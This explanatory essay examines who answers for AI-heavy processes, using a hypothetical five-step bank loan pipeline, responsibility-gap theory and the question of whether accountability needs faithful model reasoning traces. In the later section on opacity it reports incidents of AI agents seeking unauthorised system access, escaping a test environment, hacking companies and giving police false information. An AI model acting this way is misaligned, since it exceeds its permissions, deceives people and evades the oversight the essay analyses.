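# Human accountability for AI-heavy processes and why it may depend on understanding model reasoning

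## What accountability means and how an AI-heavy process works

In an AI-heavy process, AI systems do most of the steps, while people set the process up, supervise it or approve its results. The systems are usually agents, which pursue a goal over several steps and can use tools or act on other systems. The problem of human accountability is deciding who answers for this work. Concern about accountability is much older than agents. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision.

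Even so, companies now delegate on a large scale. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic told the US securities regulator that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic did not define a "contribution", but said its engineers increasingly "direct and review".

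One recurring view about such work is that the people in charge must answer for the whole process, not only for the step they performed. Another is that they can do so meaningfully only if they can find out why the models did what they did. The views are compatible, since the second adds a condition to the first, but a person can accept either and reject the other.

### From the goal to the signature

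At a hypothetical bank, AI agents process 240 loan applications a day in five steps, and one loan officer signs each decision. The officer works 480 minutes a day, which leaves two minutes per application if the officer does nothing else. One day the bank refuses an applicant because the first step fetched an outdated income record.

| Step | What the agents do | What happens to the refused application |
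|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather records | Fetch income and debt records | Fetch an outdated income record |
| 2. Extract figures | Copy out the numbers that the score needs | Copy the old income accurately |
| 3. Score | Calculate how likely the applicant is to repay | Calculate correctly from the wrong income |
| 4. Draft the decision | Write an approval or a refusal, with grounds | Write a refusal that cites low income |
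| 5. Check the draft | Compare the draft with the file | Find no mismatch, because the file holds the same old record |

Four of the five steps went as designed. The officer received a consistent file and signed it.

Before any agent ran, someone at the bank set a goal, perhaps a decision on every application within a day and a limit on bad loans. Someone else turned the goal into steps, instructions and permissions. The agents then carried out the steps, each using the output of the one before, until the file reached the officer for sign-off, which is a recorded human approval of an AI output or action. Software teams follow much the same pattern, with people working at the start and the end. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026), engineers at Anthropic choose the work, review the generated changes and decide what to merge into the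 company's code.

Several people and organisations are involved in the chain. The model developer trains the model and supplies it to others. The deploying organisation, here the bank, uses it to handle its customers' affairs. A process designer inside the bank divided the job into five steps, chose the databases that the agents search and decided where a person would step in. The users, here the branch staff who enter applications, give the agents their daily tasks. The loan officer is the reviewer. The applicant is the person affected, and had no say in these arrangements. The bank may also appoint a process owner, a person or body who must answer for the whole chain, such as its head of lending.

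Real projects involve still more people. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, a guide for project teams, adds delivery leads, policy experts and the staff who procure and prepare data. The guide treats the number of people involved as itself an obstacle to accountability, because it makes it hard to establish who should bear responsibility when the system does harm.

### Accountability as a relationship

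*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what they did. The forum can then ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the literature on algorithms uses this definition, which is narrower than the everyday one. In everyday speech, "accountable" often means little more than "well behaved".

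The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Account-giving usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum about what happened, the forum questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and the forum passes judgement. Unlike some scholars, Bovens also insists on the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without formal power to punish, and forums sometimes reward actors.

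This definition excludes transparency and control, which organisations readily offer in place of accountability. If the bank published every log its agents produced, a forum would have material to work with, but nobody would yet have the task of reading it and questioning the bank. The bank can also restrict its agents' actions or switch them off, but neither measure obliges anyone to explain a refusal. Bovens classes accountability as one form of control among many, and a retrospective one, although people who expect questions later tend to adjust their conduct beforehand.

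An actor in an organisation usually faces several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The officer's manager may care about speed, an auditor about whether the officer followed the procedure, and a court about whether the refusal was lawful. Forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to the outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Bovens describes four ways to address this, each of which identifies a different actor in the loan case.

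- Under corporate accountability the forum turns to the bank as a single body and need not work out which employee did what.
- Under hierarchical accountability the person at the top, perhaps the head of lending, takes all the blame in public and then calls subordinates to account inside the bank.
- Under collective accountability the forum may pick any member of the lending department and hold that person to account for all of it.
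- Under individual accountability each person answers in proportion to their own contribution.

Bovens finds the individual strategy the most morally adequate because it judges people by what they did, not by the post they hold. However, he was writing about organisations made up of officials. In the loan case, AI agents performed all five steps, so a forum that divides responsibility for the refusal by contribution assigns most of it to software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) assumes that only humans can be responsible agents. If that is right, the software's share either passes to a person or leaves a responsibility gap, where someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions.

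The accountable actor need not be the person who caused the harm. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) read Bovens as leaving each accountability arrangement to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party may be one that is wealthy, senior or simply able to give an explanation. A bank could therefore make its loan officer accountable for a record that the officer never saw, whether or not it would be fair to blame the officer.

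### Answering, taking blame, paying and preventing

Answerability, one part of accountability, means giving reasons for what was done. (Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. David Shoemaker, for example, ties it to a person's evaluative judgements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.) The Alan Turing Institute's guide requires that competent people be able to explain, in plain language, both the rationale for a result and the process that produced it, with no break in the chain of human responsibility from design to outcome. It pairs answerability with auditability, which means keeping records that let an outsider trace each stage. An officer who tells the applicant that the income figure was out of date, and how it got into the file, has given an answer without admitting fault.

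Blame means holding someone at fault for a harm. Cooper and colleagues, following the philosophers Helen Nissenbaum and Joel Feinberg, analyse it as causation plus faulty action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the conditions that most accounts share: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could know and consider the likely consequences, and was free to act otherwise. Someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion may therefore not deserve blame for causing one.

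The officer seems similar to the person at the switch, because the officer's signature helped cause the refusal and the officer did not know that the record was old. But ignorance excuses only people who are not to blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which immobilises the control surfaces of a parked aircraft, is still on. She is to blame for doing so if she is to blame for not knowing.

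Philosophers disagree about how far back to trace such a failure. Strong internalists hold that people are to blame only if the failure traces back to a moment when they did something they consciously believed was wrong. Neil Levy and Michael Zimmerman defend this position and think such moments are rare, so people deserve blame much less often than they receive it. Externalists require less, and some hold that it is enough if the person was capable of realising that their conduct was wrong. On the internalist view, the officer is to blame only if they at some point knowingly skipped a check they believed they ought to make. If capacity is enough, blame depends largely on what a competent person could have noticed in two minutes, which depends partly on how the bank designed the job.

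Liability is a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty, and it may or may not require fault.

- Fault-based liability falls on a person who caused harm intentionally, recklessly or negligently.
- Strict liability, as Wagner (2012) defines it in *Strict Liability*, is liability for injury or damage to another person without intention or negligence.
- Vicarious liability, in the definition of Infoplease's *liability*, is the duty of a principal, such as an employer, to pay for losses that an agent (here in the legal sense, such as an employee) causes.

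A bank could thus owe money for an officer's negligence even if no manager did anything wrong. Liability determines who pays, but a bank could compensate the applicant without finding out why its agents fetched the old record, and the same thing could happen to the next applicant.

The forward-looking duty to prevent harm concerns that next applicant. It falls most heavily on those who can change the process. The designer could make the first step reject any income record older than a set date, and the bank could give the officer fewer files. The Alan Turing Institute calls this "anticipatory accountability" and ranks it above the "remedial" kind that follows a complaint. In Bovens's terms it is closer to control, since no forum has yet asked for an explanation. The labels matter less than the fact that the duties can fall on different people, since the officer signs the refusals but the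 designer decides which records reach the file.

### What "the model's reasoning" refers to

To explain the refusal fully, someone at the bank would have to say why an agent chose the old record. People often say they want to see "the model's reasoning", which could mean any of three things.

The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. It can run to many pages. In the loan case, it might contain a line in which the agent lists two income records and picks one. Users often see a short summary instead of the trace, and a second model may write that summary. A summary that reads "income verified" would leave out the one line the officer needed. The internal computation is the vast series of numerical operations by which the model turns its input into each word of its output, including the trace. Nobody can read these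 operations as they would read text.

A summary may not accurately describe the trace, and the trace may not accurately describe the computation that produced the output. A trace is legible if a person can follow it and faithful if it reflects that computation. A trace can be legible without being faithful, and how often that happens has to be measured.

Some researchers think accountability doesn't require examining a model's internal computation. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose stated rationale serves as its account. The proposal is an auditing device and doesn't imply that the system is a moral agent. They point out that a forum in Bovens's scheme judges the explanation an actor gives, not the actor's hidden processes. They argue that even a rationale the model composes after the fact reveals the model's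 priorities and gives auditors something to connect with its training data. The comparison with human actors is limited, however, because Bovens's forum may also question whether the information is adequate, and for that it needs some evidence besides the explanation.

### Four reasons why nobody can explain a decision

Opacity means that the people concerned cannot find out why a system produced its output. People who complain about "black boxes" often confuse opacity with other obstacles that have different remedies.

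Trade secrecy can keep the people who use a system from understanding how it works. Judges in several US states have used software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a 2016 investigation showed that the judges did not fully understand how it calculated the scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, this was partly because the algorithm was proprietary. The owner of such a system could disclose how it works, and a contract or court order might require it to.

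Technical complexity is a separate problem. A bank may have every document about its scoring formula but no employee who can interpret them. In that case, it can hire a specialist.

The officer may also lack time. A file may be complete and readable but still too long to get through in two minutes. Anthropic has the same problem in software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude generates more code. More reviewers or fewer files would help, but a better view into the model might not, since it would give the officer more to read.

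Opacity in the strict sense would remain even if the bank had full access, expert help and enough time. The refused application probably involves two of these obstacles. The officer lacked time, since anyone who opens the file and checks the date on the income record can see why the bank refused the loan. It is harder to establish why the agent fetched that record when a newer one existed. The cause may be a badly written instruction that the designer can find in minutes, or it may lie in the model's internal computation, which nobody at the bank can inspect.

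Suppose the applicant complains, and the bank sends the loan officer to explain. Under part-by-part responsibility, the officer answers only for the steps they personally performed or approved, which here means a two-minute review of a consistent file. Under whole-process responsibility, someone answers for the result of the whole process, including its design and the steps done by AI, and the bank has to decide whether that person should be the officer. This case raises the questions of whether the officer answers for the signature or the process, and what anyone must know about the agents' work to answer at all.

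## The case for answering for the whole process

If the applicant complains about the refusal, the loan officer can truthfully reply that the file was consistent. The process designer can reply that every step passed its tests, and the model developer can reply that it didn't know which records the bank kept. Under part-by-part responsibility, each reply is sufficient, so nobody answers for the refusal itself.

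### How responsibility goes missing

Bovens described the problem of many hands in public institutions. Helen Nissenbaum found it in software too, and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability in a 1996 essay on computerised societies. In 2022, Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues examined how machine learning had changed the four barriers.

- Many hands work on any large program. Nobody in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and sometimes the hardware is at fault. Machine learning adds general-purpose models that one company trains and others adapt, so the bank's scoring step could inherit a fault from people who never thought about loans.
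- Developers can excuse errors as "bugs", a natural hazard that nobody can help. The excuse is more believable for machine learning, because even a good statistical model is sometimes wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can describe any particular misdiagnosis as expected.
- The computer makes a convenient scapegoat. People tend to stop looking for a human cause once they have found a technical one. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
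- Companies can own software while disclaiming liability for it in their terms of service. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found the same practice in terms that cover AI agents. They treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much of the work the agent did on its own.

A patient investigator might still get past all four. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through a chain of reused models as a technical challenge that people can address. Matthias saw a more basic difficulty in *The responsibility gap*, the 2004 article that started the debate under that name. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but Matthias argued that this stops being fair once the machine learns, because neither of them can predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines,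 which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. His later remarks focused more on power than on prediction. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

Some philosophers doubt that Matthias found anything new. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the older question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machine learning did. But they think AI makes the gaps worse, and that Matthias identified only one of the four.

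| Gap | Who is missing | How it could arise in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, because they intended, foresaw or could have prevented the harm | Nobody could have predicted that the agent would choose the old record |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people around them | The officer cannot tell the applicant why the agent chose it |
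| Public accountability | A public official who can explain a decision to a public forum | A state lender buys its agents from a private firm whose work auditors cannot easily inspect |
| Active responsibility | Someone who is aware of a duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to act on it | The designer watches processing times and never asks how old the records are |

The distinction matters because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. For example, compensating someone does not explain why they were refused, and software that explained refusals would not make the designer care about old records. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that a single technical or legal tool will be enough.

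Responsibility can also be useless when it is split among several people. Giessler's lecture slides *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (2026) summarise a 2025 account by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which an agent causes a harm but cannot bear responsibility for it. The user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator configured the deployment but not the specific act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour. In Giessler's summary everyone is responsible, "just not enough", and each share is "too thin to function". At the bank, the branch staff wanted a decision, the designer wanted a fast process and the developer wanted a capable model. Each has a part in the refusal, but too small a part to make anyone fix the first step.

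### The argument, step by step

Whole-process responsibility is a response to all of these problems. The argument for it runs as follows.

1. A chain of steps can cause harm through the way someone combined them, even when each step looks sound.
2. If people answer only for the steps they performed or approved, nobody answers for that harm.
3. Some person or organisation chose the combination, profits from it and can change it.
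4. Whoever imposes a risk on others for their own benefit, and could reduce it, owes an account when harm follows.
5. That party should therefore answer for the whole process, including the steps that AI systems performed.

Arithmetic supports the opening premise. Suppose that each of the bank's five steps is right 98% of the time and that the steps fail independently. The chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so about 23 of the bank's 240 daily decisions contain a flaw. Someone who monitored a single step would see about five errors a day and might reasonably be satisfied. Even if they eliminated those errors, the bank would still make about 19 flawed decisions a day. For 98% of decisions to be free of flaws, each step would have to be right about 99.6% of the time, and nobody who answers for only one step has a reason to demand that.

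The steps of a real process rarely fail independently. The share of flawed decisions could be as low as 2%, or about five a day, if the failures always fell on the same applications, and as high as 10%, or 24 a day, if they never overlapped. Assuming independence therefore puts the estimate near the top of that range. The calculation also treats the final check as one more step that can go wrong, whereas a good check would catch some earlier errors and lower the total.

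Each of the 23 flaws began in some particular step, as a defender of part-by-part responsibility could point out. But agents performed all five steps, and the person who approved a 2% error rate for one of them did not approve a 9.6% rate for the customer. The refusal is even harder to attribute to a single step, because the check worked as designed. It had no independent source of income data, which is a fault in how the steps were arranged.

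Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, gives a general account of harms like this. Suppose Alice and Bob each do something innocent, and their acts together cause a harm that neither intended. If we judge them by their intentions, neither is to blame. Floridi starts instead with whether the person affected ended up worse off, and works backwards to everyone who contributed. By default, each contributor is fully responsible, whatever they intended, though some circumstances can override this.

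That proposal covers too many people for this purpose, because it would make the loan officer and the branch clerk as responsible as the executive who ordered a decision within a day. The third and fourth steps of the argument limit responsibility to the party with the choice, the profit and the power, which here is the bank. Responsibility for the whole is a poor idea without that restriction. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, gives the end user "final responsibility" for using the entire chain of services, which is much less reasonable for a customer who clicked "agree" than for a bank that assembled the chain.

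The third step can also fail outright. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out that loose networks of companies with no clear hierarchy often develop automated cars, which makes it hard to say in advance who is in command. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. Nobody alive profits from it or supervises it. They suggest giving such an agent a limited legal status so that a court could seize its funds, much as maritime law lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owners are out of reach. Those funds could pay a victim, but the victim would still have nobody who could explain what happened. This problem does not arise for a bank that designs its own lending process, though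 it would arise in part if the bank bought the whole process from a supplier and could not alter it.

### The moral crumple zone

Organisations that want somebody to answer for an automated process often already have a candidate in the person whose name is on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several high-profile accidents in complex automated systems, along with their press coverage, and found a pattern in which the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control. This can protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, this can happen by accident or by intention. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, lists the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner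 and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car as examples.

The loan officer is also part of the process. As the person who signed the refusal, the officer will receive any complaint first, even if two minutes was too little time to find much.

AIhub adds that people in the crumple zone take on extra work as well as blame. They quietly correct the automated system's mistakes, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. Suppose the officer catches 15 of the day's 23 flawed decisions. The other eight get through, and the bank's records show a process that is right about 97% of the time. The more mistakes the officer catches, the less reason management has to repair the first step, and the more any remaining error looks like the officer's carelessness.

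This is a strong reason not to make a low-level reviewer the process owner. The officer did not choose the combination of steps, gains nothing from it beyond a salary and cannot change it, so the argument for whole-process responsibility doesn't apply to them. Naming them as owner would also make matters worse in practice, because the bank could easily respond to complaints by disciplining the officer after each bad refusal, and the designer wouldn't hear about the problem. The officer should still answer for their own conduct, such as signing files without opening them.

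### What makes ownership fair

A process owner can fairly be held accountable only if they have the authority to stop or redesign the process. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue that accountability must stay with at least one person who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcomes. Formal work on group decisions supports the control requirement. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) define a responsibility gap as the set of outcomes for which no participant is individually responsible. They prove that, when everyone has perfect information, a procedure has no such gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which one participant ends up able to settle the outcome. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a related result by Braham and van Hees,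 that a group ranking options against several criteria can avoid both gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one member decides for everyone.

These theorems concern idealised procedures, and a bank could avoid their conclusion by accepting that it is collectively accountable. But they show that a new job title alone will not close a gap in accountability. If the head of lending becomes process owner while the IT department controls the agents and the board sets the daily target, no one person can decide what happens to an application.

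Authority is of little use without resources. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a form of supervision in which a person sets an agent's goals, limits and conditions for asking for help before it starts, then inspects what it did and revises the instructions. They warn that a person without support will fail at this even when the technology is sound, and want institutions to treat the time and attention it requires as non-negotiable. They also note that an employer's policies may dictate part of what the supervisor can write in the instructions. It seems fair, then, that when someone higher up refuses a supervisor's request, responsibility should move up to them. If the head of lending asks for a second officer and the board says no, the board should answer for the errors that a second officer would probably have caught.

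The owner also needs information in a usable form. For Baum and colleagues, a system that produces a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read fails the test, even if all of them are correct. At a minimum, the head of lending would need the error rate of the whole chain, the complaints, and records that show which step introduced a fault. The people who watch individual steps don't have the 9.6% figure, and someone has to be able to calculate it.

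An owner who has all of this on paper may still not be in control. Baum and colleagues accept that documented instructions, inspection schedules and revision logs can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agents do. One practical test is whether the owner has ever stopped or changed the process, and what happened to them when they did.

### Objections about control, deterrence and dilution

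Many people feel that nobody should have to answer for what they could neither control nor foresee. In the loan case, lack of foresight is a weak excuse, because anyone who knew each step's error rate could predict that about 23 applications would go wrong the next day, even though no one at the bank could say which ones.

Lack of control is a better excuse, and Baum and colleagues respond to it by separating answerability from blame. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. Suppose it exposes a confidential draft, although she gave it good instructions, inspected its work conscientiously and saw nothing in its earlier behaviour to suggest it would do this. On David Shoemaker's view, she has nothing to answer for, because in that situation she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. Baum and colleagues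 adopt a reply by Kiener, a co-author of the paper, that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, and her role obliged her to use it. She therefore owes the injured person an account whether or not she was at fault. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify what she did nor admit a shortcoming and offer a good excuse for it.

They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law. It is a good reply to the objection as long as the forum keeps answerability separate from blame. Bovens's forums can impose consequences, which should depend on fault even if the duty to explain does not. A bank that dismisses whoever comes forward to explain is again treating answerability as blame.

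People can also accept responsibility without waiting for anyone to prove that they meet the conditions. The philosopher John Danaher calls this "responsibilisation". He had in mind tragic choices, in which every option requires a moral sacrifice, and thought that people should face such choices and take responsibility for the result. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends the idea to decisions that people must make under uncertainty they cannot remove, such as a radiologist's decision to defer to an AI system. Similarly, a head of lending could announce in advance that she will answer for every automated refusal, which would give applicants someone to question. But the value of voluntary responsibility depends on how free people are to decline it, and few loan officers would feel able to refuse if their bank invited them to volunteer.

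A different worry is that responsibility for everything will deter useful work. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) notes that trying to keep control over a machine's operations can undermine the benefits of automating them. A bank that had to answer for every flaw might improve its process, or it might stop lending to people with complicated finances. Part of the reply is that there are several kinds of accountability, and they need not all fall on one party. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes that the company that designed a weapon might compensate victims, the commander who deployed it might suffer a career setback, and others might face criminal liability. In lending, the bank could pay for errors and the process owner could have to explain them, without anyone's career depending on a perfect record.

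The other part of the reply is that some deterrence is desirable. Baum and colleagues say that if nobody can properly oversee a high-risk agent, its deployment should wait. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a lack of responsibility also does harm, because people who can reliably avoid blame have less incentive to be careful and victims become less likely to receive compensation. Which effect is larger in a given industry is an empirical question.

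The worry about dilution runs the other way. If the bank, the designer and the developer all answer for a refusal, each may leave the checking to the others. Whether sharing must weaken responsibility depends partly on what there is to share. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) treats it as a fixed quantity. Each party in the chain gets a weight between 0 and 1, according to how much it contributed to the harm and what it could reasonably foresee, and the institution takes whatever is left:

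institution's share = 1 − the sum of the individual shares

If the designer's share of the responsibility for a refusal were 0.5, the developer's 0.2 and the officer's 0.1, the bank as an institution would bear the remaining 0.2. The scheme assigns all of the responsibility, and it allows for an organisation to be responsible for something that none of its members did. But the bank bears less blame itself when it can assign more to individuals, so it has a reason to find more individuals to blame.

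Baum and colleagues write that responsibility is "not a pie", rejecting the idea that it is a fixed amount to be divided. If a supervisor's instructions were reasonable and the provider's system failed to follow them, both the supervisor and the provider can owe the victim a complete explanation. Dividing a fixed amount makes sense for compensation, but not for the duty to explain, because one party's explanation doesn't reduce what the other owes.

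However, the objection concerns what people will do, and they may slacken even if they owe a full account in theory. The best protection is to name one process owner who must answer first and can demand answers from everyone else. This resembles Bovens's hierarchical accountability, with the organisation also answerable, so that if the head of lending leaves, the bank still owes the applicant an answer. The philosophy is less settled on the organisation's role. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human supervisor and say that it would need further work to cover an institution in the supervisor's place.

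### Whether the gap is a real problem

In a 2022 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Peter Königs challenged those who worry about responsibility gaps to say exactly when the gaps occur and why they matter. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* distinguishes two ways to deny that there is a gap. Some people hold that conventional methods already find the right person, for instance by tracing the harm back to an earlier decision or to a supervisor. Others hold that in the supposed gap cases there is no responsibility to assign.

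The tracing view poses little challenge to whole-process responsibility. Someone who traces the refusal past the officer's signature, to the people who chose the databases and the daily target, has abandoned the part-by-part view and holds much the same party responsible. The five-step argument depends only on the claim that nobody answers for the combination if everyone answers just for their own part. That gap doesn't have to be new or impossible to close.

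The other denial is sometimes correct. A careful bank with a well-designed process will still refuse a few people wrongly, and there may be nobody to blame. Crumple zones come about when people look for a culprit in such cases. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that those who dismiss the gap underestimate the risk to forms of responsibility other than culpability. Even when nobody is to blame, the applicant needs someone who can say what happened and correct the record, and the bank needs someone with a duty to stop the first step from fetching old files.

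## Whether accountability requires understanding the model's reasoning

Suppose the bank makes its head of lending the process owner, gives her the authority and staff the role requires, and sends her to meet the refused applicant. She can explain that the income record was out of date. But if the applicant asks why the agent used that record when a newer one existed, she may not be able to answer.

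In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. They start from a series of incidents that came to light in 2026. OpenAI agents worked for several days to get unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. Anthropic agents ran commands on servers outside the company and gave a police force false information. Google's Gemini escaped from another organisation's test environment and hacked several companies. O'Keefe and Winter call the OpenAI agents' campaign a "conspiracy", a word that implies intent when applied to people. A log of the agents' actions might look the same whether they knew they were breaking a rule or had misread their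 instructions, so using the word literally requires knowing something about how they reasoned.

### The argument from opacity

Applied to ordinary work such as lending, the argument runs as follows.

1. To account for a decision is to give the reasons for it.
2. In an AI-heavy process, many of those reasons lie in the model's reasoning.
3. Someone who cannot find out what that reasoning was can only report the output or invent a justification.
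4. Neither a bare report nor an invention is an account.
5. So if the model's reasoning is opaque, the person who answers for the process gives an empty account.

Coeckelbergh gives the best defence of the opening premise. In his view, a banker who cannot explain why an AI system recommended refusing credit fails in two ways. She does not fully know what she is doing, because she does not understand her instrument, a kind of ignorance that Aristotle listed. She also fails the customer, who can rightfully ask why and expect a person to answer. Coeckelbergh thinks the customer's claim may be the more important justification for explainability, although most discussions had concentrated on what the decision-maker knows. People usually explain things to each other by picking out what the listener needs rather than giving a complete causal history, and he doubts that we should ask more of people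 who use AI. The technology only has to be transparent enough for a person to give this kind of explanation.

The second premise is widely accepted in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes the "black box" problem, in which people can see a system's output but often cannot understand the reasoning that produced it. Reasoning traces help, though they sometimes omit what caused the output. But the word "reasons" in the premise is ambiguous. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard distinction between normative reasons, which are facts that really favour a decision, and motivating reasons, which are the considerations the decision-maker relied on. The paper applies "motivating reasons" to software in a deliberately thin sense, to mean whatever information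 played the relevant part in producing the output.

The head of lending can give normative reasons without knowing anything about the agent. She can read the file, compare it with the bank's lending policy and say whether a refusal was right. Her answer addresses whether the decision should stand, but it does not explain why the bank made it. If the agent refused on some other ground, presenting her own reading as the reason would be the kind of invention described in the third premise.

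The third premise is the weakest because it overlooks that someone who knows nothing about the model's reasoning can still describe the process: which records the agents could search, how the bank tested them, how often they fail and who wrote their instructions. Johnson, a technology ethicist at the University of Virginia, argues that public debate focuses on algorithms and their opacity, and so uses too narrow an idea of accountability. She treats accountability as a social practice involving actors, forums and shared norms.

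A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth suggests how much a forum can ask for without inspecting the model's internals. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes the 2023 claim, in which families of deceased patients alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew 90% of its denials were wrong but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the tool was only a clinical guide. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the company fought for years to limit what it disclosed about the tool, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on its internal AI review board. These records could show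 whether staff felt free to overrule the algorithm, which matters a good deal to the families and has little to do with how the algorithm calculates.

The argument therefore applies to accounts of a particular decision, when the person asking wants to know what caused it. It doesn't show that a model's opacity makes every account uninformative.

### A reviewer who disagrees with the system

Baum, Mantel and colleagues make the strongest case that a reviewer needs those reasons at the moment of deciding. Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager who uses a recommendation system to choose among job applicants. The system ranks April, a Black woman, low because of a bias. Herbert has no way of detecting the bias, since a trustworthy body has accredited the system, and he follows the recommendation. He knows he is rejecting April, but he cannot know that he is discriminating against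 her. On the usual view that people are responsible only for what they could know they were doing, he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

If the system's explanation listed April's university, hobbies and postcode as decisive, Herbert might notice that the university is historically Black and compare her with similar candidates. He might still be unsure, but he could no longer claim ignorance.

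In a second, more troubling version of the story, Herbert has read the applications and put April in his top three, for good but inconclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum, Mantel and colleagues derive from this a dilemma for anyone who adds a human reviewer to an opaque system. If the reviewer and the system agree, the recommendation was pointless. If they disagree and the reviewer's own reasons are inconclusive, the reviewer cannot make a well-founded choice, and so cannot carry the responsibility they were added to carry.

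The first half of this dilemma overlooks what Herbert can learn from agreement. If he and the system each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree (0.64 ÷ 0.68). Herbert can therefore be more confident in those answers and spend his time on the cases where they differ. On the second half, the paper concedes in a note that a track record will sometimes settle a disagreement, but adds that the two records may be equally good or hard to establish. Records are especially hard to establish in lending, because the bank learns whether the people it approved repay their loans but never whether the people it refused would have.

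Baum, Mantel and colleagues want the system to state its reasons when a track record cannot settle a disagreement, so that the reviewer can see whether they and the system differ about the facts or about how the facts bear on the decision. The loan refusal involved an unnoticed disagreement about a fact. If the draft had cited "low income, from a record two years old", the officer might have caught it in the two minutes available.

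The paper concludes only that a reviewer without an explanation often escapes blame. It also allows that a responsibility gap may be tolerable when stakes are low or when a machine must act faster than a person can. An excuse that works for Herbert may not work for his employer. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that accountability requires understanding suited to a person's responsibility, but that an organisation with a duty to obtain the necessary knowledge is still responsible if it fails to obtain it. Otherwise a bank could avoid responsibility by buying an opaque system.

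### Accurate systems and poor results

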